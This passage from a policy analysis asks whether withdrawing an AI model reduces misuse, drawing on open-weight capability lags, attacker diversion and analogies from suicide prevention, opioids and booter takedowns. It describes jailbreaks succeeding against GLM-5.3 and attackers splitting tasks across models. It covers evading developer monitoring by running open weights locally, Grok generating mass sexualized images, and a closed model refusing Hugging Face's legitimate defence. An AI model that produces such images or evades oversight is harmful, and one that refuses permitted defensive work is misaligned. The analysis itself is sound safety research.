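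When no comparable model exists yet, the benefit of a withdrawal depends on how soon one becomes available. Several groups have used different methods to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

AISI finds the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counts the months between their releases. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, use Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate when the best closed models were at the level of today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI has made the same kind of estimate with its general index, which covers many abilities besides hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses another general index and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind are open models*, from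 the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, uses 17 benchmarks and measures how long open models took to pass each score after a closed model had.

| Source | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
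| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Several | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models may not be further behind on hacking than on other things. AISI found a four-month lag on narrow cyber tasks, the same as Epoch AI's general figure. The longer lags come from the simulated attack and from an index that mostly measures exploit development, so the difficulty and length of the tasks may matter more than the subject. AISI treats its simulation result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations and many more narrow tasks.

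The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The same bias probably affects private benchmarks to a lesser degree, so the lag on real work could be longer than they show. Private benchmarks can also underestimate open models, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the models, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. AISI did not tune its methods to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

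The measured lag also depends on the date. When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind on Raschka's measure. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears and reduces it. Raschka also counts a model only once it is publicly available, which excludes restricted models such as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's cyber index includes Mythos Preview, which can make the lag longer.

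All these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched. Someone planning a withdrawal needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, and after a sudden jump in capability these two lags can differ a lot. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Adding these gaps suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027.

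It seems to have happened sooner, at least in part. In late September 2026, less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. They wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived". But GLM-5.3 completed only about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Open models could evidently do this kind of work, but did not yet succeed at it as often.

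Money and hardware affect how much a short lag helps an attacker. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker can afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. Anyone who wants to run a model at home must wait longer than these lags imply. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards take up to a year to match the best models.

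For biology, the estimates are much rougher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. That is a useful hint, but it combines two fields and doesn't measure the same things as AISI's simulated attack. It would be risky to assume that the cyber lag also applies to biology, which is harder to test. A tester can see within minutes whether an exploit works, but finding out whether a model would help someone make a dangerous organism requires people to work in a laboratory, since written tests leave out the manual skill involved.

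### How short a lead can be

One closed model's lead over another can be shorter than any of these lags. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was released on April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the models were equal, as many readers of AISI's results believed, restricting Mythos Preview kept its abilities from the public for just over two weeks. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the precaution, or that it had restricted the model because the company was short of computing power.

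If Epoch AI is right about exploit development, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was longer, at about four months of ordinary progress. In the previous section's example, a four-month lead corresponded to 66 averted attacks. At the same rate, a sixteen-day lead would correspond to about nine.

OpenAI also had a specialized version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests in May that suggested it was as powerful as Mythos at both finding flaws and writing exploits. In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature, because the best open-weight model AISI tested for its July report matched closed models from November to February. AISI also warned that its results could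 not predict when open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made. Uren's argument became much stronger once GLM-5.3 was available.

A short lead can still be useful if defenders have the model and attackers don't. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But Anthropic got this benefit by restricting Mythos Preview from the start while letting defenders use it. A withdrawal that cuts off everyone would leave defenders without the tool for as long as attackers.

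### Who judges a rival's model

Much of the evidence about comparability comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Williams and colleagues at GovAI argue that a developer can rarely assess a rival's model well and has a motive to overrate its abilities. An outsider usually has to test a closed model through the public service, with its safeguards on, and may not know how to get its best performance. The rival may also have stronger versions it hasn't released. Open-weight models are easier to assess because testers don't face these restrictions.

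A developer can have a motive to find that other models are equal to its own. If it is ordered to withdraw its model, it can say that the order is pointless because others offer the same thing. If it wants to loosen its safeguards, it can say that doing so adds no risk. In advertising, however, the same developer would rather claim that its model is better. Anthropic had different interests when it assessed GLM-5.3, a competing model that it criticized for weak safeguards, but that assessment could be checked against an outside one. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

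Developers can get the answer they want without falsifying anything, by choosing which benchmark to cite. A developer could use CyberGym to argue that GLM-5.3 can replace Mythos 5, since the two are less than a point apart there, or ExploitBench to argue that it can't, since the gap is almost 24 points.

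## Where people seeking to do harm go

Premise 2 of the argument against withdrawal is that people who misused the withdrawn model will move to a comparable one if it is available. This is probably true of some attackers but not others.

Williams and colleagues set three conditions for safely matching a rival's weaker safeguards: attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

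Withdrawing a model reduces risk when attackers don't switch freely to another. An attacker who doesn't know about another model, or won't take the trouble to set it up, either gives up or carries on without AI. Someone who was combining two models is left with one. Weakening a model's safeguards also matters more when attackers don't switch freely. When they do, weakening the safeguards adds little risk and withdrawing the model removes little.

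### Knowing about other models and moving to them

People who don't know the alternatives to a well-known model will probably find them soon after it is withdrawn, because losing a model they were content with gives them a reason to look. Public debate may make the search easier, since critics who call a withdrawal pointless tend to name the models that can do the same job.

Criminals who follow the field learn about new models quickly. According to Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, which sells security services, people on Russian-language forums were discussing within days of GLM-5.2's release how easily they could adapt it for hacking. Those discussions don't show that anyone used the model in an attack, but the forums noticed it much faster than the months it took for an open-weight model to match the closed ones.

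The effort of switching depends on which model the attacker switches to. Moving from one closed model to another may take only a new account. Williams and colleagues think that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be relatively demanding, since the user may need computing power and some technical skill. But according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. An attacker who downloads one doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards.

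### Casual users and the restrictions on Grok

Some of the best measurements of casual misuse concern sexual images. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok had publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

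Websites for making or sharing such images already existed, but far fewer people used them. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted Grok's output on X over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. TechSpot reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, about 85 times the 79 an hour for the other leading sites combined. The comparison is rough, because a picture of someone in a bikini is milder than much of what the specialist sites offer, and Oh counted during a craze. But most of the people who asked Grok for these images had probably not been using the other sites.

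Grok made image abuse very easy. A user who saw a woman's photograph could type a short request underneath and get the altered picture in the same thread, without having to find a website, install anything or get around a safeguard. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts.

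X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, and announced technical measures on January 14 to stop it from undressing real people in images. X did not withdraw Grok, but these steps removed one harmful ability for most of its users while substitutes remained available.

AI Forensics measured the results on X. In a sample of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. The number of such images probably fell even more, because subscribers had accounted for only 22% of the images before the paywall. If subscribers carried on at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, every 100 images before the paywall would become 22, and the number showing minimal attire would fall from 53 to about two, a drop of roughly 96%. Some people presumably did subscribe to continue, so the actual drop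 may be smaller.

It is much less clear where everyone else went. After the restrictions on X, people could still make sexual images on Grok's own website and with its image tool, Grok Imagine. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that the abuse continued, but not that people had moved there from X. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired had reported explicit material from Grok's website on January 7, two days before the first restriction, so some of these users were already there.

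Estimating the diversion share would require counting images on Grok's other products and on the specialist sites, both before and after the change. Diversion to the specialist sites would be easier to detect, because even 5% of the demand on X would have added about 335 images an hour, more than four times their previous output.

A count would not show a change in the kind of harm. The images on X were public by default and often appeared under the victim's own post. AI Forensics describes the material from Grok Imagine as vastly more explicit, but Grok Imagine's users can choose whether to share it. Someone who moves from X to Grok Imagine may make a more explicit image but humiliate the victim less publicly.

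### People who depend on a supplier

Many people who do harm with AI pay for a service or ask someone else to do the work, so they never choose a model themselves. On a board of the forum 4chan, for example, users post requests for sexual images and others fulfill them. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on this board, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 86.1% were requests for fake sexual images of people who had not consented. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

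People who buy from a supplier don't need to know about other models or be able to run one. If the supplier replaces a withdrawn model, all of its customers move too, perhaps without noticing. Suppose ten suppliers serve 1,000 customers, and the two largest serve 800 of them. If only those two switch, the diversion share is 20% counted by supplier but 80% counted by customer. Suppliers also have more practice and more to gain than the average user, so they are more likely to make the effort to find a replacement.

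Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also studied what happened when a meeting place for these people closed. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. The researchers followed 4chan and two unnamed websites, A and B, for 23 weeks after the House vote.

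The researchers used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without these events. They weighted other categories of pornography on the same sites so that the combination matched the deepfake category's history before the vote, then compared the two afterward.

| Site | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 |
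| Website A | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B | Posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 |
| 4chan | Posts on the requests board | +3,294 |

Two other categories on Website B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the shutdown and the new law had mainly moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it.

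Activity didn't collapse, but the increase looks too large to have come only from MrDeepfakes users. An extra 111 contributors a week comes to about 2,560 over 23 weeks on Website A alone. According to an earlier study that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, only 1,880 people had posted media on MrDeepfakes. The larger figure may count some people more than once, because the researchers treated anyone who returned after two months without posting as newly active. Even so, Website A must have attracted many people from elsewhere. Its increase also began in mid-March, several weeks before MrDeepfakes closed.

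Better image tools could explain part of the rise. They would increase the number of deepfakes but have little effect on the other kinds of pornography in the comparison, so their effect would look like an effect of the shutdown and the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't fully rule out other causes, and mention a British online safety law with a compliance deadline in March. The study is therefore good evidence that the trade continued after the loss of one large site, but weaker evidence about how many of that site's users moved elsewhere.

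MrDeepfakes was a site for sharing images and learning how to make them. Its closure did not affect the image models, so suppliers who had used the site could keep using the same tools. They would have more to replace if they lost a model, especially if their service depended on something only that model could do.

### Skilled and organized groups

Experts can probably switch models fastest. In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack after a leading commercial model refused to help (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Skilled attackers could presumably make the same switch, though it was unusually easy for Hugging Face because hosting open-weight models is its business. A criminal group with less experience would need longer.

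By then, the security company Graphistry had called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" work in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Given the lag that Lee and Barry measured, attackers who move from a closed model to an open-weight one lose some capability, which still gives them a reason to stay. State-backed hackers can probably afford the hardware to run large open-weight models themselves, and some may already do so for work they want to hide. If they do, withdrawing a closed model would affect only the tasks for which they still preferred it.

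Organized groups don't always choose the most private option. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that militants of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. They used these services even though the operators could read their requests. The militants may have found closed models easier to use, gotten better answers from them, or not expected anyone to be watching. If they chose closed models for convenience, withdrawing one would probably lead them to another, whose provider could still detect them.

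Counts of detected misuse probably exaggerate how much attackers prefer closed models, because people who run an open-weight model at home leave no records for a developer to search. This bias affects developers' reports more than journalists' reports, because journalists can learn which models a group uses from its members.

### Using several models together

An attacker can also divide a harmful job between two models. A capable model with strong safeguards does the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the easy parts that are plainly malicious. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* on insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts. In each case the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone.

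The models in these experiments are now far out of date, and current ones have different abilities and safeguards, but the general point doesn't depend on the particular models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a paper by other researchers, cites the experiments and is about protections against misuse by people who hide what they are doing.

If attackers combine models, withdrawing one can reduce risk even when all of them continue with an equally good alternative. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed with either A or B alone, and 5% succeed with both. If people make 1,000 attempts a month with both models, 50 succeed. If A is withdrawn and all 1,000 attempts continue with B alone, 20 succeed. The withdrawal prevents 30 successes a month with a diversion share of 100%, although the argument against withdrawal implies it would prevent none.

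This benefit disappears if a third model can take A's place in the combination. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the capable model only had to be good at work that looked harmless. In late 2026 several companies sell models that can do such work well, so an attacker who loses one could use another. Withdrawing A would help most if it were much better than every other model at the difficult steps.

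The experiments also suggest that a developer can miss misuse when it monitors its users. If A receives only the harmless-looking parts of an attack, its developer may never notice that A contributed to it. The developer would then underestimate both the misuse of its model and the effect of withdrawing it.

### Leaving a monitored service

The risk after a model is withdrawn depends as much on where attackers go as on whether they move at all. Those who leave a closed provider for a different kind of service may avoid some or all of the provider's safeguards, as well as the chance that the provider will report them to the police or other companies.

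| Where the attacker goes | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer's other models | The developer, which may already know the account | The developer |
| A rival's closed model | The rival, which starts without that history | The rival |
| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | The host, if it looks | The host, though other hosts may offer the same model |
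| An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | Nobody else | Nobody |

SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows how much refusal rates can differ between models. The nonprofit gave the model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

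The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar but less extreme conclusion. Its summary says that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have blocked some of these questions, so SaferAI's result may partly reflect the tasks it chose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

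According to Anthropic, the next version, GLM-5.3, was no better protected. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, though the comparison may favor Claude because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, these companies can still fix every copy of their models.

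A much less capable model can be more useful to attackers if its safeguards are weaker. Suppose one in ten harmful requests gets past model A's safeguards, and a fifth of those lead to a successful attack, so 2% of attempts succeed. Model B refuses nothing but is only a fifth as capable, so 4% of attempts succeed. Withdrawing A then raises the risk if more than half of the attackers using it move to B.

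Withdrawing A has the opposite effect on experts who can get every request past its safeguards. Their attacks succeed 20% of the time with A and 4% with B, so the withdrawal cuts their successful attacks by 80% even if they all switch to B. The same withdrawal could therefore help casual attackers and hinder expert ones, though many casual attackers who knew about B would already have left A. B's lower ability is realistic, since CAISI's full report found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

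People who switch to a model that no provider monitors may also make more attempts each, a number that the formula in "How to calculate the change in risk" held fixed. Suppose 250 people misuse model A each month, and each makes four attempts before the developer bans them. At a 2% success rate, their 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes. After the withdrawal, 175 of them (70%) run model B on their own machines. The success rate is still 2%, but nobody bans them, so each makes ten attempts. Their 1,750 attempts produce 35 successes, so the withdrawal has increased successful misuse even though 30% of the attackers gave up.

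How realistic this is depends on how well the developer enforced its bans. If banned users opened new accounts and carried on, monitoring did little to stop them, so they would gain little by leaving. The danger is greatest when the withdrawn model's developer was good at catching people and nobody monitors the most convenient alternative.

Open-weight models also help people whom closed models refuse for no good reason, as Hugging Face found when it was under attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

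## What happened in other fields when one of several substitutes was removed

Researchers have hardly any direct evidence on how many people would keep misusing AI after losing one model. They have much better evidence from medicine, policing and social media, where governments and companies have often removed one dangerous product or service while others stayed available. In some cases, total harm fell by nearly as much as if no alternative had existed. In others, it returned to its earlier level within weeks, or increased.

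### Household gas in Britain

In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to homes in England and Wales contained carbon monoxide, and 40% of suicides there were by gas. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 suicide by gas had almost disappeared. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that total suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries.

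Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many people switched to another method. Forty percent of 5,714 is about 2,290 deaths from gas. If all of these people had found an equally deadly alternative, the total would have stayed the same. It fell by 2,021, so deaths by other methods rose by about 270, or 12% of the deaths from gas. Attributing this rise to switching assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. The overall figure also hides marked increases in suicides by other methods in some age and sex groups (Kreitman, 1976, *The coal gas story*).

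Clark and Mayhew argue that people take their own lives when their restraints are weakened and they have a means at hand that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can save someone. People who switch to a less deadly method are also more likely to survive.

The same change seemed to achieve less elsewhere. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons. In Scotland, suicides by gas fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but all suicides fell by only 0.9. In the Netherlands, the total rose by 31%. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, thought suicide was becoming more common in both countries for other reasons, which hid the benefit, but they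 could not rule out switching to other methods. The Dutch figures support them at least in part. Gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people and suicides by other methods rose by 34.2, so switching can explain at most 40% of that rise.

Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions to see whether larger falls in suicides by the restricted method went with larger rises in suicides by other methods. Complete replacement would have given a slope of −1, and they found −0.06, close to no relationship. But suicides by other methods rise and fall for many reasons, and that variation would flatten the slope even if some people switched methods.

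The closest parallel in AI is people who misuse a model on impulse, such as those who asked Grok to undress a woman whose photograph they had just seen. Many of them will probably drop the idea if the tool is gone when the urge comes. The parallel is poor for anyone with a lasting plan. It is also limited because many people found the alternatives to gas harder or more frightening, whereas a second chatbot is no more unpleasant to use than the first.

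### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides between 2008 and 2011 because they caused many of its suicides, but left other pesticides on the market. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) found that the suicide rate fell from 18.3 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015. The rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate of suicides by other methods barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1.

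Knipe and colleagues also used police records to project the 2001–2010 trend forward and compared the projection with what happened. This comparison shows more switching, because suicides by other methods had been falling before the bans and then stopped. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted, 394 more suicides by other methods (the paper's text gives 645) and 495 fewer suicides in total. The three numbers come from separate calculations and don't quite add up, but total suicides appear to have fallen by about half as much as pesticide suicides, relative to the trend.

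Some people may have switched to other pesticides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* reports that two products responsible for 7% of pesticide suicides in a hospital study of 2002–08 accounted for 56% in 2011–16. A product's share of suicides can rise just because other products were banned, so this doesn't show how many people switched. The banned pesticides had killed an unusually large proportion of the people who took them, so those who did switch were more likely to survive. Rice yields kept rising, so the bans apparently did farmers little harm.

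Withdrawing the most capable AI model could work in the same way, since attackers who moved to a weaker one would succeed less often. But a downloaded model can be used indefinitely, whereas farmers' pesticide stocks eventually run out once a government stops imports.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was hard to crush. Patients could still take the drug as prescribed, so the change was more like adding a safeguard to an AI model than withdrawing one, but it did remove the product that misusers wanted.

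Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse was before 2010, when pills that were harder to abuse replaced the original ones. The new pills should have mattered most where misuse was highest. Before the change, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same course in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Afterward, OxyContin misuse fell most in the high-misuse states, and heroin deaths rose most there. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pills led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the change caused up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, but found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

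Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar result with a different method in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Using a statistical test, they dated the change in the trend in heroin deaths to September 2010, one month after the switch to the new pills. They then divided the states into four groups by how available heroin had been and how much oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, people had consumed. Heroin deaths rose in every group, but most where both had been high. For each opioid death that the new pills prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

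Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but point out that this can't explain such a sharp break in 2010. The timing and the differences between states together make a strong case that the new pills caused much of the later increase.

Only a minority of OxyContin users may have switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 users, 33% of whom said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs. Of those, 70% had switched to heroin, or about 23% of the whole sample. The sample was small and came from treatment programs, but it suggests that even if only a small share of users switch, they can cancel the benefit of a removal if the substitute is dangerous enough.

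The longer-term results were worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017 and found that those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. They conclude that the move to illegal drugs helped those markets grow and raised the total number of overdose deaths. People had expected deaths to fall eventually because the new pills would reduce the number of new addicts. Powell and Pacula's finding is less certain than the one about heroin, because other differences between the states could have influenced the result over seven years.

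The parallel in AI is a user who switches from a closed model with strong safeguards to an open-weight model with none. The drug case is more extreme because people who are addicted to a drug can't easily stop using it when their supply ends. Few people need an AI model this way, though a criminal who earns a living with one might be nearly as persistent.

### Paid attack services and darknet markets

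Booters are criminal websites that customers pay, often a few dollars a month, to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. They are one of the closest parallels to AI models because customers need little skill, many booters offer much the same service, and police have repeatedly shut some of them down.

In December 2018 police seized the domains of 15 booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of them was attracting substantial traffic at a new address three days later. Its operators had registered the address six months earlier and kept it in reserve. An earlier study by Collier and others found that attacks fell for only a few weeks.

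The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effect with records from traps that detect attacks, data from a network security company and the booters' own published figures. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the operation may have caused only part of the drop. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, all of which returned, and attacks did not clearly fall.

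The booters that reopened after the first operation had 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Judging the operation by those sites alone would overstate its lasting effect, because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations, and new ones opened. A developer that withdraws a model could make the same mistake, because its own records will show that misuse of the model has stopped.

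Warnings to potential customers had a longer effect than website seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on other countries rose. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

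A seized booter can reopen under a new name, but nobody can relaunch a withdrawn closed AI model without its weights. However, a person who loses one AI model can find another more easily than a booter's customer can, because AI companies advertise, while booters have to avoid the police and have almost disappeared from search results.

Darknet markets, hidden websites where people trade drugs and other illegal goods, recovered quickly too. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) examined Bitcoin payments on 31 markets between 2013 and 2019. When one closed, total trade fell only briefly, because users moved to other existing markets. Those who moved had traded more than those who didn't, so the share of trade that survived was larger than the share of users who moved. Some traders already used several markets, so they didn't need to find a new one. *Identifying key players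 in dark web marketplaces* (2023) found that buyers who used several markets did more than sellers to keep trade going after a closure.

When the darknet market AlphaBay was closed in 2017, many of its users moved, as the police had planned, to Hansa, a market the Dutch police were secretly running. Displacement can therefore help the authorities if they can monitor the substitute. The same might be true if a withdrawn model's users moved to another closed model, where the developer can monitor use.

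### Banned Reddit communities

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

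Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and fewer newcomers joined. The members who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, so the new sites had more posts per member than the Reddit communities had. But most of the 8,651 Trump supporters matched by username became less active after moving. The most active quarter of them posted about a fourth as much as before. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because people who are unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next.

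The Trump community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favorite targets, such as Democrats, the share that a computer model rated as severely toxic rose by 42%. The incel community showed no significant change on this measure. If the Trump community's posts about its targets fell by the same 55% as its posts overall, the number of severely toxic ones still fell by about 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). But a smaller group can still be more dangerous if the remaining members encourage one another to act, and counting posts doesn't measure that.

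Other removals had less effect. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) cites research on Parler, a social network popular with the American right. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler in 2021, its users did not spend less time on fringe platforms overall. They had several similar sites to choose from, whereas the Reddit communities lost access to a huge general audience. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that people banned from Twitter were more active on Gettr, another fringe network, than similar users who were not banned.

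The Reddit results probably make withdrawing a model look more effective than it would be. A replacement forum is less useful to each member when the others don't move there too, but a replacement model works just as well however many people switch to it. The drop in newcomers is more relevant, since people who come across a popular model and misuse it out of curiosity might never look for a less familiar one.

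### Reviews of crime prevention

Criminologists have long argued about whether preventing a crime in one place just moves it elsewhere, an effect they call displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Displacement occurred in 26% of the 574 observations where it could have appeared. In 27%, crime also fell outside the project's target, which is called a "diffusion of benefit".

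The 26% figure is the proportion of observations that showed any displacement, however small, not a diversion share. Evaluations can also miss crime that moved somewhere the researchers didn't look. According to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, however, displacement tends to be smaller than the gain when it occurs. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of projects covering larger areas, also found displacement uncommon.

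Criminals can also change their methods. CREST Research's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes how, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, smugglers recruited port employees to help them move cocaine.

These reviews are good evidence that displacement is not always complete. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a burglar has to travel to another neighborhood and learn which houses are easy to enter, while someone who loses an AI model can open another on the same computer.

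### What predicts displacement

Four things explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Predictor | Removal helped more | Removal helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of motive | Short crises (household gas) | Addiction (OxyContin) |
| Effort of switching | Other methods difficult or repugnant (household gas) | Several markets already in use (darknet) |
| Harmfulness of the substitute | Less deadly pesticides (Sri Lanka) | Heroin (OxyContin) |
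| Time until a replacement appears | No return of toxic gas | Hours or days (booters) |

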